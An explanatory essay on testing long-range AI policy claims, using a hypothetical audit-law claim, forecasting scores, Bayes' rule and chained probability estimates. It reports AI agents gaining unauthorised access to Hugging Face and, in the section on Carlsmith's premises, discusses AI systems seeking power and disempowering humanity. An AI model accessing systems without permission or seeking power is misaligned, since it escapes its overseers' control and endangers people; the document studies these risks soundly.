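# Testing long-range AI strategy claims through near-term predictions

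## Why strategic claims about AI are tested through nearer predictions

Much of the argument over how governments and companies should handle artificial intelligence concerns outcomes decades away. People argue that licensing the largest training runs, slowing the release of new models, or keeping one country ahead of another would make a catastrophe less likely. Each of these is a *strategic claim*, meaning a claim that an action changes a long-run outcome of AI development compared with not taking it. The *ultimate question*, or U, is the distant outcome that matters and that nobody can check soon. Because U can't be resolved in time to be useful, some forecasting researchers propose testing strategic claims against events only a few years away.

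As an invented example, take the claim that legally required annual independent audits of the largest AI developers lower the probability of U by at least a tenth, compared with the same world without the audits. U is the event that AI causes the death of at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2045. Suppose someone gives this claim, which we call the audit claim or H, a 0.40 chance of being true. All the numbers attached to the audit claim, including the 0.40, are illustrative and not anyone's estimates.

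### The missing feedback

A weather forecaster who gives a 70 per cent chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained, and after a year has several hundred results to learn from. Someone who believes the audit claim gets no such feedback.

Long-range strategic claims about AI can take decades to test directly. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored forecasts about nuclear proliferation and national borders made in 1988 and 1997, the last of which could not be checked until 2022. The results were somewhat encouraging, since specialists beat generalists on proliferation, though not on borders. But the researchers had deliberately chosen slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success, and a parliament considering an AI audit bill now cannot wait 25 years for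 a result.

Old forecasts don't provide much evidence either. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for evidence of how accurate forecasts made ten or more years ahead had been, and found it hard to learn much from them. Some were too vague to judge, such as a 1964 prediction that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Forecasters rarely said how confident they were, and in many cases nobody seems to have had a concrete plan to check the results.

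Even if everyone is patient, U happens at most once, and we can learn little about a probability from one outcome. Suppose one person gives U a 2 per cent chance and another gives it 20 per cent. The first then gives a 98 per cent chance of reaching 2045 without a catastrophe, and the second gives 80 per cent, so both can keep their views if that happens. A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence, but it would come much too late to be useful.

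The last difficulty is that the audit claim compares a world with audits to a world without them, and only one of these will ever exist, so waiting can't settle it. If lawmakers require audits and no disaster follows, the audits may have prevented one, or none may have been coming. Researchers can test a school or hospital policy by trying it in some places and not others, but there is only one world in which to try an AI policy. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes conjectures about what a policy would have done as "counterfactual claims that can never be objectively resolved".

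There is some evidence of how people reason when feedback is this remote. In *Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Existential Risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) had specialists debate threats to humanity with *superforecasters*, generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions. After four months, neither side had changed the other's views much, despite incentives to share their best arguments. The participants most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range. The researchers suspect that people look for confirming evidence when they are at less risk of being embarrassed by the result. This would explain the pattern, but so would a sincere belief that the danger will arrive late.

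### The proposal

A long-range strategic claim about AI can be tested through nearer events that would be more or less likely if the claim were true than if it were false. Forecasters assign probabilities to these events in advance. As each event happens or fails to happen, people evaluating the claim raise or lower their confidence in it. The size of the change depends on how much the event's probability differs between the case where the claim is true and the case where it is false.

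So far, forecasters' accuracy on near events has not helped identify whose views about U to adopt. The 2022 tournament behind the debate just described had 172 questions, of which 38 had been resolved when the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) analysed the results. *What Did Forecasters Get Right and Wrong in the Largest Existential Risk Forecasting Tournament?* compared short-run accuracy with beliefs about long-run risk and found correlations that were all close to zero. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall, and both badly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance, and specialists 8.6 per cent, to the gold-medal performance that AI systems reached at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The next set of questions resolves in 2030 and might change these findings. Until then, a near event needs to bear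 on the reasons for thinking the claim true, and not just on the reputation of the people who hold it.

Four more terms are needed before going further.

- An *indicator* is a nearer event or quantity whose value is evidence about the ultimate question or the strategic claim. Example: the number of countries whose laws require audits of AI developers.
- A *crux question*, c in formulas, is a question whose answer would change someone's view of the ultimate question or the strategic claim. Example: by the end of 2030, does a developer delay, restrict or withdraw a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its day) and cite a legally required audit? Call this the restriction question.
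- A *conditional forecast* is a probability for one event given that another happens. Example: P(U given c), the probability of the catastrophe supposing that the restriction question comes out yes.
- *Resolution criteria* are the written rules by which a judge later decides whether a question has come out yes or no. Example: a public statement by the developer that names the audit counts, and an anonymous leak does not.

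Whether something is a crux depends on the person. If you doubt that developers would ever hold back a product because of an auditor, the restriction question matters a great deal to you. If you think auditors can't recognise a dangerous model, a few withdrawals may not change your mind.

### Where the idea comes from

The best-known version of the proposal comes from national security. In the *Foreign Affairs* essay *A Better Crystal Ball*, Scoblic and Tetlock (2020) try to combine two ways of thinking about the future whose practitioners tend to distrust each other.

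One method is scenario planning. After 1945 nobody had experience of war between nuclear powers, so Herman Kahn, a physicist and mathematician at the RAND Corporation, wrote imagined histories to provide what he called "ersatz experience". Scenarios can help a government imagine a wider range of futures, but not decide which one to prepare for. RAND's 2020 study of Chinese strategy ended with four possible versions of China about thirty years later, from triumphant to imploding, and no ministry can plan equally for all of them.

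The other is probabilistic forecasting, in which people give numerical probabilities in answer to precisely worded questions. By Scoblic and Tetlock's account, the top performers in one large US government tournament scored 30 per cent better than career CIA analysts who had access to classified information. But accuracy falls towards chance at three to five years, and questions precise enough to score are usually too narrow to guide a strategy. For example, forecasters can estimate the chance that a naval skirmish kills two Americans by December, but a policymaker wants to know how far China will threaten American interests over the coming decades.

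Scoblic and Tetlock proposed using clusters of short-range questions to give early signs of which scenario is emerging. For a scenario in which China triumphs, they suggested asking whether China would control the island of Itu Aba at the end of 2020, whether its economy would grow by more than ten per cent in 2023, and when its state broadcaster would overtake Voice of America among African audiences. A rise in the Itu Aba forecast from 10 to 20 per cent should not decide the matter by itself, but if all the forecasts in the cluster shift the same way, a government has reason to reconsider. It can do so early because forecasts change before the events happen.

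Each question also has to pass the clairvoyance test, which means that someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what the words mean. For example, "Will I fall in love?" would have to be replaced with a question like "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?" The purpose of resolution criteria is to make a question pass this test.

The weak point is the choice of questions. People are poor at telling, as events unfold, which ones will turn out to matter. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020), a report on the essay, gives the case of the gene-editing technique CRISPR: when the original paper appeared in 2012, no journalist covered it. Scoblic and Tetlock answer that a varied cluster keeps any single signpost from counting for too much, much as a varied portfolio spreads financial risk. That helps with random misjudgement. It helps less if every question in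 the cluster comes from the same mistaken theory. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock see a general trade-off here between rigour and relevance, since the questions that resolve quickly have a debatable link to the long-run risk and the plainly relevant ones may take decades. (The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, put a simplified version of the clusters to work on its forecasting platform Foretell, as CSET's *Future Indices* explains.)

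AI researchers asked for something similar in the same year. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) set out a research agenda developed by the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of everyone's answers, and then answer again. Fifteen experts named the questions they thought most pressing, and twelve of them rated the pooled list for importance and feasibility. One question was how to break abstract AI technologies down into targets that are easier to forecast. The agenda suggested a modest trial, predicting the score on a language benchmark from the sizes of the largest trained model and the largest cleaned dataset.

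The entry rated most important, at 4.62 out of 5, was how to validate forecasts of AI progress. Gruetzemacher and colleagues left open whether near-term progress can validate a longer forecast before it resolves. They had predictions about technology in mind, and strategic claims are even harder to validate because they also require a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, which nobody will observe.

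### Scores and calibration

Once a near-term question has resolved, a *scoring rule* turns the forecast and the result into a number. The most common is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a probability of 0.8 to a country passing an audit law by the end of 2027 scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the law passes and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Answering 0.5 to every question always scores 0.25. Some researchers, including Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, double these figures so that the scale runs from 0 to 2, so scores from two sources can be compared directly only if both use the same scale.

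The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. For the same 80% forecast, it is ln(0.8) = −0.22 if the law passes and ln(0.2) = −1.61 if it doesn't. With this score, higher (closer to zero) is better.

Both rules are *proper*, meaning that forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes an event has a 0.7 probability and reports 0.7 can expect a Brier score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 1 instead worsens the expected score to 0.30.

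Brier and log scoring differ in how they treat small probabilities, which are common in forecasts of catastrophe. If an event happens after one forecaster gave it 1 per cent and another gave it 0.1 per cent, their Brier scores are nearly the same, at 0.980 and 0.998, but their log scores are −4.6 and −6.9. A forecaster who had called the event impossible would get a log score of minus infinity, which no later forecasts could offset. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend log scoring for existential risks for this reason.

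*Calibration* is a property of many forecasts taken together. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70 per cent of the events given a 70 per cent chance happen, and likewise for other probabilities. Scoblic and Tetlock report that the political experts in Tetlock's earlier research were not well calibrated, since events they called certain happened only 80 per cent of the time. Good calibration alone does not show much skill, because, as Muehlhauser points out, anyone can look well calibrated by giving 50 per cent to heads on every toss of a fair coin.

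All of this requires events with outcomes we can eventually check, and calibration requires many of them. A forecast on the restriction question can be scored in 2031, but a belief in the audit claim can never be scored, so it has to be assessed differently.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so the illustrative 0.40 for the audit claim becomes 0.40 / 0.60, or about 0.67. The rule is then one multiplication:

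new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose, again for illustration, that the restriction question has a 0.45 chance of coming out yes if the audit claim is true and a 0.20 chance if it is false. A yes has a likelihood ratio of 0.45 / 0.20 = 2.25, which raises the odds from 0.67 to 1.5, or a probability of 1.5 / 2.5 = 0.60. A no has a ratio of 0.55 / 0.80, about 0.69, which lowers the odds to 0.46 and the probability to about 0.31.

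Evidence that is equally likely whether or not a claim is true has a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't change anyone's confidence in the claim, however dramatic it is. But even a ratio far from 1 doesn't make a question useful if the event is very unlikely to happen. In Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock's example, a Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would sharply raise the risk of nuclear extinction but is far too improbable to wait for, while small naval skirmishes in the South China Sea are much more likely and would barely change the risk. Useful questions are about events between these extremes, which are likely enough to watch for and would still noticeably change the estimate.

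The arithmetic is simple, but the 0.45 and the 0.20 are hard to estimate. Both are judgements, because nobody has been able to compare worlds where the audit claim is true with worlds where it is false. Someone who sets the two figures closer together will learn less from the same event. The method helps by making people commit to these judgements beforehand, when they don't yet know which answer would suit them.

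Testing a strategic claim starts with wording it so that evidence could count against it, then breaking the argument or scenario behind it into observable parts. Those parts are the basis for the crux questions, their resolution criteria and the conditional forecasts. The people who will use the answers choose signposts, agree in advance what each would change, and revise the claim as the answers arrive. The next step is to consider how the link to U can fail: an indicator may improve while the outcome does not, organisations may start to aim at the indicator, and AI capabilities may change too suddenly for earlier evidence to apply.

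## Stating the claim so that evidence could count against it

People who support AI laws rarely word their claims so they can be tested. State Senator Edly-Allen, who sponsored a 2026 Illinois law on AI audits, said in a statement from the Illinois Senate Democrats that the law puts safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs". In a press release, California Senator Jerry McNerney's office praised his bill, SB 813, for helping to ensure that AI "remains safe and beneficial". Nobody expects a forecast in a press release, but it is hard to think of an event in the next twenty years that would prove either statement wrong.

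To be testable, a strategic claim has to specify the action, who takes it, what would happen otherwise, the outcome that matters, the size of the effect and the date.

### Rewriting a vague claim

A supporter of the claim "regulation makes AI safer" can always point to whichever kind of regulation seems to be working, since regulation includes licences, liability rules, disclosure duties and much else. Naming one action prevents this, as in *annual independent audits of AI developers make AI safer*. Evidence about disclosure rules, which make up most existing rules, then no longer counts. California, New York and the European Union mainly require developers to assess and report their own risks, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), whereas Illinois adds a check by outsiders.

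The next step is to specify who acts. The claim becomes *laws that require the largest AI developers to undergo annual independent audits make AI safer*, which excludes voluntary audits and audits of small firms.

"Safer" also needs a comparison. Without one, people tend to compare the present with the past. Even if audits help, AI could easily be more dangerous in 2032 than in 2027 because the models are more capable. Adding *compared with the same world without the audits* rules out before-and-after comparisons. It also rules out comparing audited developers with unaudited ones, which are smaller and differ in many other ways.

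The outcome is still vague, since "safer" might mean less fraud or fewer biased hiring decisions. The audit claim replaces "safer" with U, which would mean more than 800 million deaths at today's population. The Illinois law has a much lower threshold. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. Audits might prevent several incidents of that size without affecting U, if the largest disasters would happen in some other way.

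With a size and a date added, the claim reads:

> Let U be the event that AI causes the death of at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2045. Legally required annual independent audits of the largest AI developers lower the probability of U by at least a tenth, compared with the same world without the audits.

The size rules out a benefit too small to matter, and the date rules out one that arrives in some later century.

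### The audits now in law and in company pledges

Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of large AI developers when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The bill, formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires these developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 1 January 2028. A developer is large if it has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the findings. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. A developer that fails to have an audit faces a penalty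 of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

The audit claim can use this definition of the largest developers. The law comes from one state but has a wider effect, because developers release the same models across the country. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the Illinois, California and New York laws together as a de facto national standard. That standard would not cover developers that stay out of the American market, so anyone who thinks the main danger comes from those developers should give the audit claim a lower probability.

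The claim also depends on what the auditors check. In Illinois, they assess whether the developer has met the act's requirements, which include publishing and following its own plan for managing catastrophic risks, and they review its internal controls. The developer sets the risk thresholds in that plan, so one with lenient thresholds could pass. The act also gives auditors no power to stop a release. Someone could reasonably expect these audits to achieve little but audits that tested the models directly to achieve a lot, so strategic claims about the two kinds need separate probabilities. The running example assumes audits of the Illinois kind.

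California's governor signed two related bills on 9 September 2026, but neither requires developers to undergo an audit. SB 813 gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for approving "independent verification organizations", which developers are free not to use, according to the bill text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). AB 1405 regulates the auditors. According to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may conduct the audits the law covers. A count of "AI audit laws" in these two states would include three, but only one takes the action named in the audit claim.

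On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). The auditor assesses whether the company's controls are working and reports to a committee of the company's board. The accord does not provide for a common auditor or a single testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*), and it has no formal enforcement mechanism (Baker Botts, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026). According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies undertook at a meeting on 3 December to hire their external auditors by the end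 of 2026 and to aim for a first board review of compliance by 31 January 2027.

If the companies keep these promises, outside auditors will have been at work for a year before the Illinois requirement begins. This makes the audit claim harder to satisfy, because legally required audits must then be compared with voluntary audits rather than with no audits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that U has a probability of 5 per cent with no audits, 4.6 per cent with voluntary audits and 4.25 per cent with legally required ones. The legal requirement lowers the risk by 15 per cent compared with no audits, which would make the claim true, but by only about 7.6 per cent compared with voluntary audits, which makes it false.

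The running example uses the second comparison. In the world without the requirement, companies do whatever they would have done anyway, which might include dropping their voluntary audits once public attention moves on. The more likely they are to drop them, the more the legal requirement is worth.

Congress could change the law again. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, a bill that includes independent outside evaluation. Illinois lets developers follow a federal law instead of its own if the federal audits are at least substantially equivalent. The audit claim names a type of requirement rather than a particular statute so that it would still apply if the requirement moved from state to federal law.

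### Three claims that people run together

Arguments about audits often mix three claims:

- U has a certain probability, such as 5 per cent. This is a claim about how high the risk is.
- Lawmakers will require annual independent audits. This is a claim about whether anyone will take the action.
- The audits lower the probability of U by at least a tenth. This is a claim about whether the action changes the risk, and only this one is a strategic claim.

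Evidence for one of them need not bear on the others. In July 2026, for example, many AI agents gained unauthorised access to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Someone might reasonably raise their estimate of U after this incident, but they would learn little about audits from it unless they also knew whether an auditor would have found the fault beforehand. A yearly review of a company's compliance might well have missed it.

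The signing of SB 315 was strong evidence that audits will take place, but not that they work. Someone who gave the audit claim a probability of 0.40 on 5 July should therefore have given it about 0.40 on 7 July, unless they learned something from the details of the law, such as the limits on what the auditors check. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, seems to move from the second claim to the third in his comment on the accord, which The Western Journal also quotes. He wrote that the commitments "should give people more confidence" that the technology will work as intended. That follows only if the audits are good at finding problems and the companies then fix them.

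Someone who rejects the audit claim can still have more reason to want audits than someone who accepts it, if they think the risk is higher to begin with. Suppose one person thinks that audits would reduce the probability of U from 2 per cent to 1.6 per cent, and another thinks they would reduce it from 30 per cent to 29 per cent. The first expects a reduction of a fifth and accepts the claim, while the second expects a reduction of only a thirtieth and rejects it. But the second expects audits to remove a full percentage point of risk, compared with 0.4 points for the first.

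Some evidence bears on more than one claim. If an auditor finds that a developer has been ignoring its own safety thresholds, that is a reason to think both that the risk is higher than it seemed and that audits are useful. Lawmakers may also require audits because the danger is growing. Catastrophe could then be more likely in worlds with audits even if the audits help, and forecasters have to account for this when they make conditional forecasts.

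### The size of the effect and the date

"By at least a tenth" in the audit claim means a tenth of the risk, not ten percentage points. Suppose U happens in 50 of a thousand copies of the world without the audits. The claim is then true if, leaving luck aside, U happens in 45 or fewer of a thousand copies with them. Anyone who puts the risk without audits below 10 per cent could not expect it to fall by ten percentage points.

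A claim that doesn't specify the size of an effect and when it should appear can be defended against any result. For example, if an AI system causes a serious accident in 2035, a supporter of "regulation makes AI safer" can say the accident would have been worse without regulation. If there is no accident, they can say regulation is working, and if the evidence looks poor for a long time, they can say the benefits may be yet to come.

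Nobody can directly observe whether the audit claim is true either, but audits that remove a tenth of the risk have to change what developers do, and people can observe that. If eight annual rounds, from 2028 to 2035, led no developer to delay a release, tighten its controls or repair a fault, it would be hard to keep believing the claim. A vaguer claim, that audits do "some good", could still be true.

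The threshold of a tenth is arbitrary, and a real user would first ask how large a reduction would justify the cost of the audits. The threshold also has to be one that evidence can test. If it were a thousandth, the next few years would look almost the same whether the claim was true or false. If it were a half, most people would give the claim such a low starting probability that ordinary evidence could not raise it far.

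The date involves a similar compromise. If U had to happen before 2030, audits that begin in 2028 would have only two years to make a difference. If the deadline were 2100, their effect would depend on decades of later laws and inventions, so what happens by 2030 would be weaker evidence about the claim. A 2045 deadline gives the audits 17 years. Under any deadline, delay counts as prevention. If audits postponed a catastrophe from 2044 to 2046, they would have prevented U as the claim defines it. Some people would value the two extra years, and those who don't may prefer a later deadline.

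### The starting probability

The audit claim's starting probability of 0.40 is invented and is not an estimate of how likely audits are to work. In a real case, each person testing the claim would write down their own probability before looking at any of the evidence they plan to use.

A single probability also lumps together all the ways the claim could be false. The remaining 0.60 includes the possibilities that the audits lower the risk by only 8 per cent, do nothing, or raise it by giving people false confidence. Two people could both say 0.40 but disagree about which of these is the likely alternative. They can show the difference by giving probabilities for several thresholds, such as any reduction at all, a reduction of at least a tenth, and a reduction of at least a quarter.

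A person's starting probability affects their final probability, but not how strong the evidence is. In the running example, the yes to the restriction question that raises 0.40 to 0.60 would also raise a sceptic's probability from 0.10 to 0.20 and a supporter's from 0.70 to 0.84.

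## Breaking an argument into steps with probabilities

Two people who both give the audit claim a probability of 0.40 may doubt different parts of the argument for it. If one expects Congress to scrap the requirement and the other thinks auditors will miss everything dangerous, they should watch for different events.

Writing the argument as a chain of steps brings the difference out. Each step gets a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones have happened, and the product is the probability of the whole chain. For three steps:

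P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The equation is always true. The numbers people put into it may be badly wrong, and forecasters disagree about how often they are.

### The audit claim as a chain

The main argument for audits is that they uncover faults, which developers then fix. Five things have to happen for this to lower the probability of U by at least a tenth. The probabilities below illustrate what someone might write down on a first pass.

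| Step | An assumption behind it | A sign to look for | First pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The requirement stays in force | Congress does not replace state audit laws with something weaker | At the end of 2030, a state or federal law still requires yearly outside audits | 0.90 |
| 2. Auditors get access | Developers hand over internal records as well as their published safety plans | Audit reports list the records and systems the auditors examined | 0.65 |
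| 3. Audits find serious problems | A review of compliance and internal controls can detect dangerous faults | An audit report describes a developer exceeding its own risk thresholds | 0.65 |
| 4. Findings change what developers do | Fixing a fault costs developers less than ignoring it | The restriction question comes out yes | 0.65 |
| 5. The changes lower the probability of U by at least a tenth | Much of the danger comes from audited developers and from faults auditors can find | Investigators trace a serious AI incident to an audited developer and a fault of that kind | 0.70 |

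The first step is about whether an audit requirement lasts once lawmakers have adopted it, which is a separate question from whether they will adopt one. A law that Congress overrode in 2029 would probably do little about a catastrophe in 2040.

Multiplying the five numbers gives 0.17, less than half of the 0.40 the same person gave when judging the claim as a whole, so at least one of the two figures must be wrong.

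By the early 2030s there should be good evidence on the first four steps, but the fifth will remain a judgement about U. Even if events confirmed the first four beyond doubt, the chain's probability would be only 0.70, the table's figure for the fifth step. A yes to the restriction question would be weaker evidence than such confirmation, since a developer might cite an audit to explain a delay it wanted anyway.

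### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, applied the method to the size of the risk rather than to a policy. He gave six premises about the world by 2070 and assigned each a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true.

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power (such as science or military strategy), make and carry out plans, and understand how power would help those plans: 65 per cent.
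2. There are strong incentives to build them: 80 per cent.
3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will, but that still look attractive to deploy: 40 per cent.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause over $1 trillion of damage: 65 per cent.
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40 per cent.
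6. This is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential: 95 per cent.

The product of the six probabilities is 0.051, or about 5 per cent. Carlsmith thought he would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. In May 2022 he added a note saying his estimate had risen above 10 per cent, though he gave no new figures for the individual premises.

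Modest changes in confidence can move the answer that far. Adding ten points to each premise, with the last capped at 100, gives 0.75 × 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.75 × 0.50 × 1.00 = 0.127, or about 13 per cent. Taking ten points off each gives 1.6 per cent. Few people could say whether their confidence in the third premise is nearer 40 or 50 per cent, yet uncertainty of that size on every premise produces a nearly eightfold range. Carlsmith found an even wider range, from about 1 to about 40 per cent, when he tried low and high values. He also admitted that his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent, depending partly on his mood.

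The least likely premises have the most influence on the answer. Raising one of the 40 per cent premises to 50 multiplies the answer by 1.25, while raising the 80 per cent premise to 90 multiplies it by only 1.125. In the audit chain, steps 2 to 4 are therefore more worth investigating than whether the law survives.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that estimates like this are prone to an error he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Kaufman (2016) quotes his account and replies to it in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*.

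Yudkowsky's main complaint is that people estimate the probability of each step without updating on the success of the earlier ones. His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who divided Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into six stages. If Trump reached the later stages, he would already have beaten expectations several times, so Silver should have revised his view of Trump when estimating those stages. Yudkowsky suspects Silver kept using his original view. Even people who know they should update find it hard to update enough on a success they are only imagining.

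He adds that people often overlook other routes to the same result and prefer moderate probabilities to extreme ones. Someone who wants a conclusion to look unlikely can therefore keep adding steps until the product of the probabilities is close to zero.

Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares made the same objection in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He points out that someone who wants to look reasonably uncertain will give each step a probability of about a half. Six such steps multiply to about 1.6 per cent, and three to 12.5 per cent. Carlsmith's 5 per cent lies between the two, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects the multi-step format.

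Soares also put his own probabilities into both versions of the argument. He got 77 per cent with three premises and 69 per cent with all six, so adding steps did lower his answer. But that eight-point drop is small compared with the gap between his 77 per cent and Carlsmith's 5 per cent, so most of their disagreement must come from something other than the number of steps.

Carlsmith anticipated this objection and wrote the three-premise version himself. His probabilities for it (65, 35 and 20 per cent) also give about 5 per cent, but this is a weak check because he deliberately kept the two versions consistent. He also restated the argument in terms of survival, which gave a probability of 95 per cent. Soares replied that this is the same calculation in reverse, since humanity survives if any one premise fails. He wanted an argument in which survival requires several things to go right.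 In his example, which doesn't use his real estimates, survival requires twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. With probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 per cent for these, the probability of survival is only 22.5 per cent. Carlsmith replied that humanity might well survive without all three.

His broader defence is that some arguments need many things to be true. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, it is right to multiply the probabilities. He thinks the AI argument has at least three separate parts: the systems arrive, controlling them is hard, and people fail to cope. He also doubts that the missing routes account for more than half of the risk. But he accepted part of the criticism and was considering a higher probability for his fifth premise, because worlds with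 a trillion dollars of damage may also tend to be worlds where humanity loses control altogether.

Yudkowsky had called Kaufman's own estimate about cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Kaufman answered that he had made every step conditional on the earlier ones and could see only one realistic route to revival. He also had no motive to add unnecessary steps, because he wanted cryonics to work. He argues that the method works well in business, where companies multiply the shares of customers who get through each stage of a sale. The business example is weaker evidence for using the method on AI strategy, because a company can measure those shares on thousands of customers, but nobody has measured how often AI developers act on an audit.

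The objection gives good reason to distrust any product of this kind until someone has checked it for these errors, though it doesn't show that Carlsmith's 5 per cent is too low.

### Repairing the chain

The first check is whether each step's probability takes the earlier steps into account. Suppose, again for illustration, that access, findings and developers' responses (steps 2 to 4) all depend on how firmly officials enforce the audit law. Firm and lax enforcement are equally likely, and each step has a 0.9 chance under firm enforcement and a 0.4 chance under lax enforcement.

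Someone who judges the steps separately gives each the average, 0.65, as in the table. The three together then come to 0.65³ = 0.27. But the correct figure is

0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.4³ = 0.40

The separate judgements are too low because each success is evidence of firm enforcement. If auditors get access, the probability of firm enforcement rises from 0.50 to 0.69, and the probability that they find serious problems rises from 0.65 to 0.75. If they find serious problems, the probability of firm enforcement rises to 0.84, and the probability that developers respond is 0.82. With these values, the probability of the whole chain is 0.90 × 0.65 × 0.75 × 0.82 × 0.70 = 0.25, up from 0.17.

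Most people can't do this in their heads. It is easier to make the common cause a separate step, as Carlsmith suggests in his exchange with Soares. Here, that would mean first estimating how likely firm enforcement is, then judging the other steps twice, once assuming firm enforcement and once assuming its absence.

The chain may also leave out ways for the claim to be true. Audits could work by deterrence, for instance. A developer that expects an auditor in March may repair its worst faults in February, so the auditor finds nothing serious and step 3 fails, though the law has done its job. Nobody can list every such route, but the calculation can include a branch for all of them together:

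P(H) = P(chain holds) + P(chain fails) × P(H given that the chain fails)

If the claim has a 0.20 chance of being true when the chain fails, its total probability is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.40.

Deterrence also makes the sign for step 3 harder to interpret. A run of clean audit reports could mean that auditors are missing the faults, or that developers are fixing them in advance. To tell which, one would need to know what developers changed in the months before each audit.

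The last check is to compare the total with a direct estimate. They agree here only because the example's numbers were chosen that way. In practice they often differ, and neither is automatically better. A gap is a reason to look for a step that seems too low, a missing route, or a direct estimate based on little more than a general liking for regulation. Adjusting the steps until they produce the original number is tempting but uninformative. Writing down a reason for each change before multiplying again can guard against this.

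### Evidence on whether decomposition helps

Psychologists have found that people tend to judge an event more likely when its description lists its parts. For example, people give a higher combined probability to dying of heart disease, cancer or some other natural cause than to dying of natural causes, although these are the same thing. Support theory, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994, holds that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves.

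Support theory gives another reason to expect low estimates from a chain of required steps, because each step draws attention to a way the chain could fail. People should judge failure more likely when they are given five ways for audits to fail than when they are asked only "Will audits fail?" The first version of Kaufman's cryonics estimate may show the effect, because he had included so many categories of "other" that failure for unspecified reasons came to 75 per cent. Listing many routes to success biases the estimate upward in the same way, which is a reason to keep the unlisted routes in one branch.

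The effect of decomposition on accuracy seems to depend on the question. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, asked 280 people to estimate ten quantities, either directly or by estimating parts and multiplying them. For the yearly number of car accidents in the United States, direct estimates were wrong by a factor of 93 on average, and decomposed ones by a factor of 1.9. Decomposed estimates were more accurate for five of the six very large quantities.

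It did worse on three of the four small ones. People who directly guessed the yearly number of Argentine immigrants to the United States were off by a factor of about 5, while those who worked through the parts were off by a factor of 47. The parts were no easier to estimate than the whole, and errors in one part tended to go with errors in another. MacGregor and Armstrong warn that errors in the same direction compound. If two parts are each 20 per cent too high, their product is 44 per cent too high. Similarly, if each of the five steps in the audit chain is 10 per cent too low, the product is 41 per cent too low.

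They recommend decomposition for extreme quantities that people are very unsure about. A tiny annual risk of catastrophe might qualify. The audit claim's probability of 0.40 is not extreme, and its steps may be nearly as hard to judge as the claim itself. The study also tested quantities found in an almanac, not the probabilities of future events.

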